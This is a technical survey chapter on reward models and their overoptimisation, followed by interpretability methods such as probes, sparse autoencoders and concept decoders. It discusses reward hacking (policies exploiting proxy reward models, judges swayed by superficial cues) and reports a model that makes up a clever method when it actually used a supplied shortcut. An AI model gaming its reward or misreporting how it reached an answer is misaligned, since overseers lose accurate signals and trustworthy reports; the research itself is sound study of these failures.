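Because nobody has a formula for a good answer, developers collect people's judgments of sample answers and train a *reward model* to predict those judgments. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has thus learned a concept of a good answer, and the later training searches for the answers it scores highest, like a search for the image that a classifier scores as most face-like. Researchers have run this kind of search with text and measured where quality starts to fall.

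### A classifier of pairs

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The training data therefore usually consist of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a person preferred and an answer $y_l$ that lost. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, converts the rewards $r$ of the two answers into the probability that the first one wins:

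$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give the first answer a 73% chance. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss from the cow and camel calculation, with a difference of rewards in place of the score $f(x)$. It is a classification objective because the target is only which answer was preferred, and being able to reproduce either text does not in itself lower the loss. Like any classifier, a reward model can learn a shortcut.

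Rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense, or that it resembles the answers people compared. If longer answers usually won, a reward model may give length a positive weight, and its score can then keep rising as answers grow far longer than any in the data.

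### Scalar heads, judges and implicit rewards

The standard reward model is a language model with a *scalar head* in place of its output layer. This head is a small layer that turns the network's features into a single number. A *generative judge* keeps the original output layer and writes a verdict. In *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives an instruction, a question and two answers, and replies "A" or "B". To score a single answer, *GRAM* has the judge compare it with a reference answer in both orders, then averages the probabilities that the answer being scored wins. Other judges write out their reasoning before the verdict.

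Despite its name, a generative judge is a discriminative classifier, because it models the probability of a verdict given the answers. A generative classifier would model $p(\text{answer}\mid\text{good})$ and $p(\text{answer}\mid\text{bad})$ and compare the two. If "A" and "B" are the only possible verdicts and the network gives them scores $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, the judge's loss when A is better is $-\log\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)$, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

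Wang and colleagues also use *label smoothing*, which trains the judge towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the correct verdict instead of 1. They show that this adds a penalty to the same loss:

$$-\log\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)+\varepsilon\,(Z_A-Z_B).$$

At their setting of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss is lowest when the difference is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Without the penalty, a larger difference always lowers the loss.

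An *implicit reward model* has no separate head or verdict. It computes the reward from the probability that a language model $\pi$ gives to the answer, relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Implicit reward models come closest in form to a generative classifier. If $\pi$ described good answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ described all answers, Bayes' rule would make $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ equal to $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)-\log p(\text{good}\mid x)$. But developers train them with the Bradley-Terry loss, which does not require $\pi$ to describe good answers accurately.

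### Proxy and gold scores

Measuring overoptimisation requires a reliable judgment of quality at every stage of the search, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

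They used two kinds of search. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO repeatedly adjusts the language model, or *policy*, to raise the proxy score. They measured the distance from the original model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

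so choosing among 1,000 answers corresponds to a divergence of 5.9 nats.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger $\beta$ means the gain starts to fall sooner. According to these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to $n=60{,}000$.

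Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed the same and $\beta$ fell, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size scored close to chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

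A common safeguard is to penalise divergence from the original model, which corresponds to the typicality constraint discussed earlier. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, quality still rises, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the training data, such as very long ones, for which the score no longer predicts quality.

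This suggests fresh labels should help, as they helped the discriminator in the face generator. Under the reinforcement learning formula, dividing the search into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model for each adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. This gain is calculated, not measured, and it assumes the constants stay the same in every round.

The gold model is also a stand-in for human judgment. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, but not the gap between people's judgments and what they really want. Gao and colleagues add that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

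### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

In this theory, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. Even a perfect ranking of $2M$ answers can only identify the best of them, whose expected quality grows as $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Further search does not help once it has used all the information in the comparisons.

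They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scalar proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. A formula proportional to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Under either logarithmic formula, the score improves slowly as comparisons are added. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

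The upper limit in the theory applies however one trains the reward model, but the training objective could still matter. The theory treats the qualities of different answers as independent, so comparing one answer with another gives no information about a paraphrase of either. Real reward models generalise between paraphrases, and the objective could affect how they do this. The experiments also never trained a policy, and every candidate came from an ordinary language model, so the search could not reach the strange answers that reinforcement learning may find.

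### A scalar head against a judge

Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models and generative judges from the same language models on the same 400,000 comparisons. They tested both on 1,000 new pairs from the same source and on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a separate collection covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Reward model | Language model | New pairs, same source | RewardBench |
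|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8 billion parameters | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Judge | 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Scalar | 3 billion parameters | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Judge | 3 billion parameters | 65.3% | 78.8% |

The scalar models scored 2.5 to 3 points higher on familiar data, and the judges scored about 6 points higher on unfamiliar data. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the judges' lead is more certain. The scalar models' lead could partly be chance, although it appears at both sizes.

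The comparison does not isolate one cause. The judge reads both answers together and keeps its pretrained output layer, while the scalar model scores each answer separately and needs a new output layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge's longer and more varied inputs make training harder, which discourages overfitting. Both models learn from labels, so the results are not evidence in favour of modelling the answers themselves.

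Their full method, GRAM, first trains the judge to write both answers given the question, then trains it on verdicts with label smoothing. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.4% on familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench. Label smoothing alone had raised the ordinary judge's RewardBench score only to 80.7%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to write the answers.

### Keeping the text loss

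A new scalar head starts with random weights, and Kumar and colleagues had shown that such a head can distort pretrained features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the language model's output layer next to the reward head. Both layers use the same features, and training minimises

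$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The text loss in the version that worked most reliably trains the network to give the preferred answer a high probability. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are external datasets of human preferences.

| Comparisons in training | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
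| 400,000 | Scalar head only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Scalar head only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were larger on the outside sets than on familiar data. Freezing the pretrained features altogether worked worse than ordinary training on all three sets, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, so the features needed some adjustment to the task. In Li and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, learning to predict the text alongside the label did not reduce reliance on a shortcut. Their network started from random weights, whereas the reward model already had useful features for the text loss to preserve.

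Yang and colleagues also optimised against these reward models, after training them as proxies for a gold model on 20,000 comparisons it had labelled. Using the 7-billion-parameter proxies to select from up to 405 answers raised the gold score by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under PPO, both the gold and proxy scores rose when the reward models were trained with the text loss, but without it the gold score soon began to fall while the proxy score rose. The method also remained effective when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

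The benefit may depend on the language model. When Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to their scalar models, RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the one with 3 billion. Accuracy on familiar pairs also rose for the larger model and fell for the smaller one.

### When the reward depends on the wording

Implicit reward models often generalise worse than those with a scalar head, even with the same data, loss and starting model. One suggested reason is that an implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model learned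 to recognise correct routes without learning to write them. It distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, against 98.0% for the scalar model, but produced no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation in the way the reward depends on individual tokens. Suppose every answer is one word, the network's features $h$ are fixed, and training prefers "yes" to "no". If $u$ is the output weight vector for each word, the difference in implicit reward is

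$$\beta\,(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h+\text{constant}.$$

Training changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". The rewards of "sure" and "nope" were equal at the start, so they stay equal, and the model's accuracy on that pair is 50%. A scalar head instead applies one set of weights to the features of the whole answer, so raising the reward of "yes" also raises the reward of "sure" if their features are similar.

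Implicit reward models, which score an answer using the probability a language model gives it, can do worse than chance on longer answers, because raising the probability of one wording may lower that of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained four small language models as both implicit and scalar reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models' accuracy was still 100%, while the implicit models' fell to about 2%.

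Implicit reward models' disadvantage was specific to changes in wording. In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on comparisons from general chat, scalar reward models usually did better than implicit ones when the answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. A judge that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer is good also uses a language model's output probabilities, but it behaved like a scalar model in the main respects. The weakness therefore comes from scoring the probability of the answer's own words, not from using output probabilities in general.

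Kasa, Raavi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failures of their generative text classifiers, which also score every word. But the implicit models learned from comparisons, so their failure does not show that a true model of $p(\text{answer}\mid\text{good})$ would fail the same way.

### Optimising against both kinds

Wang and colleagues also optimised against both scalar models and judges. In the best-of-n test, each reward model chose among up to 244 answers, and a separate "oracle" reward model, trained on preferences close to the test questions, scored the chosen answer. The judges' choices scored higher than the scalar models'. Beyond a divergence of 3 nats, or about 54 answers, the oracle scores of the simpler reward models fell, while GRAM largely avoided the decline.

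Weaknesses appeared sooner under PPO. The oracle score rose with GRAM but began to fall early in training with the simpler reward models, though policies trained with judges generally did better than those trained with scalar models. The oracle was a scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, which should if anything have favoured the scalar reward models, since similar models tend to make similar errors.

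The judges' lead may also come from the form of their reward, which is the probability of beating a reference answer. That probability cannot exceed 1, while a scalar reward has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing each answer with a reference makes PPO more stable. Running PPO on the scalar model with $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$ as the reward would show how much of the lead comes from the judge itself. Judges can be exploited too, since superficial cues can sway them, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

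### Why accuracy is not resistance

Accuracy tests use ordinary pairs of answers, whereas an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one bad answer in a thousand, which it scores above everything else. It misranks about 0.2% of random pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%. If it selects the best of ten answers, it picks a bad one 1% of the time. With a thousand answers, it does so 63% of the time, because $1-0.999^{1000}=0.63$.

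Wang and colleagues' results show that accuracy on familiar data can be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter reward models and the win rate of the policies after PPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a baseline answer, and it was 4.6% before PPO.

| Reward model | New pairs, same source | RewardBench | Win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
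| Scalar with text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 5.3% |
| Judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 6.8% |
| Judge, some weights frozen | 65.4% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| Judge with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 12.6% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on familiar pairs produced the weakest policy. RewardBench accuracy predicted the ranking of the policies better, with only two neighbouring models out of order, but five models are too few to establish a rule. GPT-4, itself a language-model judge, may also favour answers optimised for another such judge.

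Held-out performance may be more informative about robustness to optimisation among reward models of the same design. Gao and colleagues expected scalar models with equal loss on held-out comparisons to be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

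## Finding concepts inside a model by classification or by reconstruction

Researchers usually study which concepts a trained network has learned by training a second, much smaller model on its activations, with its own objective. A linear probe learns from labels to recognise activations that contain a given concept. Other methods learn to reconstruct the activations or predict text from them, and researchers then look for concepts in the result. The choice of objective matters because a direction that detects a concept well can be poor for changing the network's behaviour.

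### Signal and noise in two channels

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal $s$ plus noise $n$, and a second sensor picks up only the noise. The recording is

$$h=\begin{pmatrix}s+n\\ n\end{pmatrix}=s\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+n\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

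The weights $w=(1,-1)$ recover the signal exactly, because $(s+n)-n=s$. A classifier that learns to detect the signal will therefore give the second channel as large a weight as the first, although the signal lies along $(1,0)$ and is absent from the second channel. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the origin of a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

The two directions also have different effects when used to edit the recording. Adding $(1,0)$ to $h$ raises the signal by 1 and doesn't change the noise. Adding $(1,-1)$ raises the signal by 2 but also lowers the noise by 1, so the edit changes something unrelated to the signal.

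They also respond differently to distribution shift. Let the signal be $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The weights $(1,-1)$ then classify every example correctly, while the first channel alone is correct 84% of the time. If the noise in the two channels becomes independent after training, subtracting one channel from the other no longer cancels it. The classifier's output is then the signal plus two separate noises, and its accuracy falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)\approx76\%$, below the 84% that the first channel alone still gives.

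A correction called the *Haufe transformation* recovers the signal's direction from the classifier's weights. It multiplies them by the covariance of the recordings, $\Sigma_h$, and divides by the variance of the signal, which is 1 here:

$$\Sigma_h w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the transformation to magnetic recordings because raw weights are often large for sources that only help cancel noise.

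### Probes, concept vectors and differences in means

In a neural network, the entries of the activation vector take the place of the sensors. A logistic-regression probe finds whatever weights separate the classes, including weights like $(1,-1)$ that cancel other variation. The same is true of a *concept activation vector* as it is usually computed. A researcher trains a linear classifier to separate activations for pictures of striped things, for example, from activations for other pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher then measures how the network's output changes as the activations move in that direction. If the classifier cancels noise, some of the change in output may come from the noise.

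A *difference-in-means* direction involves no classifier. It is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, credit the method to Marks and Tegmark, who studied how language models represent true and false statements. In the two-channel example it gives $(2,0)$, because the noise averages out. More generally, if a share $p$ of the examples contain the concept and $y$ is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, then

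$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)=p(1-p)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

so the difference in means shows how each activation varies with the label. Multiplying the weights of linear discriminant analysis, discussed earlier, by the covariance within a class also gives the difference in means.

The method's weakness is that it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the outline is $\pm1$, the ground is $\pm3$, and the ground matches the label 90% of the time. The difference in means is 2 for the outline and 4.8 for the ground, so a cow on sand scores $2-3\times4.8=-12.4$ and is classified as a camel, whereas a linear classifier trained for long enough would use only the outline. Collecting as many cows on sand as on grass, and likewise for camels, would remove the ground from the difference.

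### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences in means can find a concept only if someone has thought of it and collected examples. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. It learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the encoder and decoder as

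$$z=\sigma(hW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and the loss as

$$L_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero, and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the latents that remain. The list of latents is much longer than the activation vector because researchers suspect that networks use overlapping directions to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. After training, a language model usually writes a description of each latent from the texts that activate it.

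Each latent has two directions. Its encoder direction determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen apply Haufe and colleagues' argument to these two directions. The encoder is used to detect the concept, and its weights may partly cancel other signals, so the decoder direction is the more natural representation of the concept.

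The loss also determines which concepts get a latent. Reconstruction usually favors large features, and this loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, so activating one more lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$ and a concept shifts the activations by a length of 0.5, representing it reduces the squared error by at most 0.25, so the SAE leaves it out, even if the network's output depends strongly on it. A probe could still detect the concept easily if little else varied in that direction.

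The sparsity penalty also favours merging concepts that occur together. If every cow in the data comes with grass and the two always have the same relative strength, one latent for the pair adds $\lambda$ to the loss, while two separate latents add $2\lambda$. An SAE can therefore learn two correlated concepts as one, even without labels.

### Detection against steering

*AxBench* compares these methods on two tasks, using two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. For each of four layers, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, including negatives, and a language model wrote the texts that contained the concept. The detection test also had hard cases, where a related word appeared in a different sense.

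For the second task, *steering*, they added a method's direction to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The table gives averages over the four layers, and the detection scores are AUCs.

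| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe and the difference in means were equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. The two-channel example predicts this gap, but the result doesn't prove that explanation because the study did not measure whether the probes were cancelling noise. Applying the Haufe transformation to the probes' weights and steering with the result would test this directly. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either method.

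SAEs did poorly at detection when Wu and colleagues chose latents by their written descriptions. Choosing them with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the descriptions, rather than the latents, caused much of the problem. The higher score only matched that of a classifier that counts words, and the better detectors did not steer better.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. The method measures how strongly the direction is present in a text and adds the direction to the model's activations in proportion to that strength. Training adjusts the direction to make answers containing the concept more probable, so the loss includes the effect of the intervention. ReFT-r1 had the highest steering score of any method that edits activations along a single direction. A next-token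 loss alone was not enough for a high score, since a simpler vector trained that way scored 0.026.

### Do reconstructed features survive a shift?

An SAE might still help a probe generalise. If its latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them should be less able to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising which news headlines had appeared on a front page. They passed a language model's activations through an SAE, which had learned its latents by reconstruction. They then used the labels to select the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

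They then tested whether someone who already had five ordinary methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't help with small or unbalanced training sets either. For randomly flipped labels, they instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and logistic regression did better on average.

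To test robustness to distribution shift, they used eight tasks with altered test data, including translated texts, changed names and harder versions of grammar and logic problems. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect whether an English text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but only 0.64 on French translations. It was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one.

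The written description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not mention this limit. A reconstruction loss doesn't penalise an SAE for using different latents for the same concept in two languages, as long as the SAE reconstructs the activations for both accurately. A latent can seem to represent a concept in the texts used to describe it but cover only part of that concept in other texts.

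Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the probes were relying on irrelevant latents by having a language model rank the latents for relevance and removing the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. The more serious problem was that the relevant latents did not transfer.

One result favours reconstruction. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that responded to ungrammatical text seemed to conflict with many of the labels. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences also contradicted about a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, and that probe was much more accurate than logistic regression. The single latent was trained only on activations, so it could not have learned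 the labellers' mistakes, although labels did help to select it. On the full set of corrected labels, all three methods did about equally well. The corrected labels are also models' judgments.

Earlier work reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of it to a weak baseline. When both used only the last token of a text, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probe use its strongest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probe could learn which tokens to attend to.

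Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tested how well detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts generalised to prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. The two results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

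Better reconstruction may not solve the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

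### A partial reversal for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They relabelled the latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active, and matched the latent to the tag that this share predicted best. They removed rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

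To steer, they set one latent $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. In terms of the activations, this amounts to

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the latent's decoder direction. The encoder affects only how far the activations move.

With the new labels, SAE steering scores for several forums came close to those of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. In *AxBench*, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model, while SAEs had scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better overall, but SAE steering nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept.

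Part of the improvement comes from an easier test. *AxBench* required a direction for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the pairs of latents and topics that matched best and set the steering strength separately for each latent. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a topic like baseball is simpler than many of the original descriptions. Their results show that an SAE contains some directions that steer well, but not that it contains one for every concept a user might need.

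Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents selected mainly for detecting a topic also tended to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising. The SAE's separate decoder may help explain it. An ordinary probe has one direction for both detecting and steering, while an SAE learns a second direction for putting the concept back into the activations.

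### Training a model to predict from activations

Reconstruction treats all parts of the activations alike, whether or not they affect what the model does. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead train an encoder to keep what helps predict later text. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

1. Take a passage of web text and cut it into a beginning, a middle and an end of 16 tokens each.
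2. Have the model read the beginning and middle, and record its activations on the middle.
3. Reduce the activations at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts.
4. Give only these concepts to a decoder, which is a copy of the model with LoRA weights, and have it predict the end of the passage.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{PCD}}=-\sum_t\log p_D\big(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,E(h)\big),$$

where $E(h)$ is the list of active concepts, $x_t$ is a token from the end of the passage and $x_{<t}$ the tokens of the end before it. Huang, Choi and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as the user's job. The encoder never sees the question, so its concepts have to serve for many different ones.

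They compared these concepts with SAE latents trained on the same text, scoring both by how well a written description of a concept predicted where it would be active in new passages. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the predictive concepts scored higher. With more data, the predictive concepts stopped improving, and SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output probabilities, instead of its activations, levelled off in the same way, which suggests that the cause is the predictive objective and not the decoder. Huang, Choi and colleagues think this objective may be too easy to satisfy.

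The ranking was different for answering questions. When a frozen SAE replaced the predictive encoder, the decoder did poorly on questions about users' age and gender, which it had not been trained to answer. With the predictive encoder, it eventually matched LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the activations without compression. Part of the advantage may come from training the encoder and decoder together, which is not possible with a frozen SAE.

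In another test, they added the direction for a concept, such as oceans, to the model's activations on the message "Hi." The decoder, which was trained with the predictive objective, named the concept more often than LatentQA or the model itself did. But the SAE, which was trained on reconstruction, had the better dictionary for people to read, because more of the 16 entries closest to the added direction were directly relevant to the concept.

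Some of the decoder's answers are less informative than they seem. Huang, Choi and colleagues gave the model questions about large prime numbers along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked how it reached its answer, the model usually made up a clever method, while the decoder often reported the shortcut. However, the decoder received activations from the user's message, which mentioned the shortcut, so it could have been reporting the message's contents rather than how the model reached its answer. Cases where the message contains a hint that the model doesn't use would show which of these the decoder reports.

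The same uncertainty affects explanations of refusals. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. Huang, Choi and colleagues treat this agreement as independent evidence because they produced the descriptions separately. But some agreement is expected, since the decoder's only information about the activations is the list of active concepts. A request for bomb-making instructions may also activate legal concepts without those concepts causing the refusal.

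The arithmetic example has stronger support. The model often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Researchers had earlier suppressed date-related neurons in a Llama model, which corrected the error. That experiment shows that the model uses the date information, which could not be established from the decoder's answers or the active concepts.

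### Choosing an objective

The evidence favours a classification loss on the raw activations for detecting a concept that people can label. A difference in means takes less compute and can work as well, but it needs examples balanced for attributes that aren't part of the concept. An SAE latent is worth checking against the labels when the labels may be wrong.

Detection accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a direction for intervention. Differences in means and decoder directions are better starting points than a probe's weights, and training on the effect of the intervention worked better still in *AxBench*. If the only aim is to change what a model writes, prompting is still hard to outperform.

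The strongest case for reconstruction is explanation, because reconstruction can find concepts that nobody thought to label. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell human text from a chatbot's. An SAE latent that responded to punctuation led them to a flaw in the data, where the chatbot's texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts did. The SAE was a convenient way to find the flaw, but they later found it with an ordinary probe too, by running the probe over millions of tokens and looking at where it was most active.
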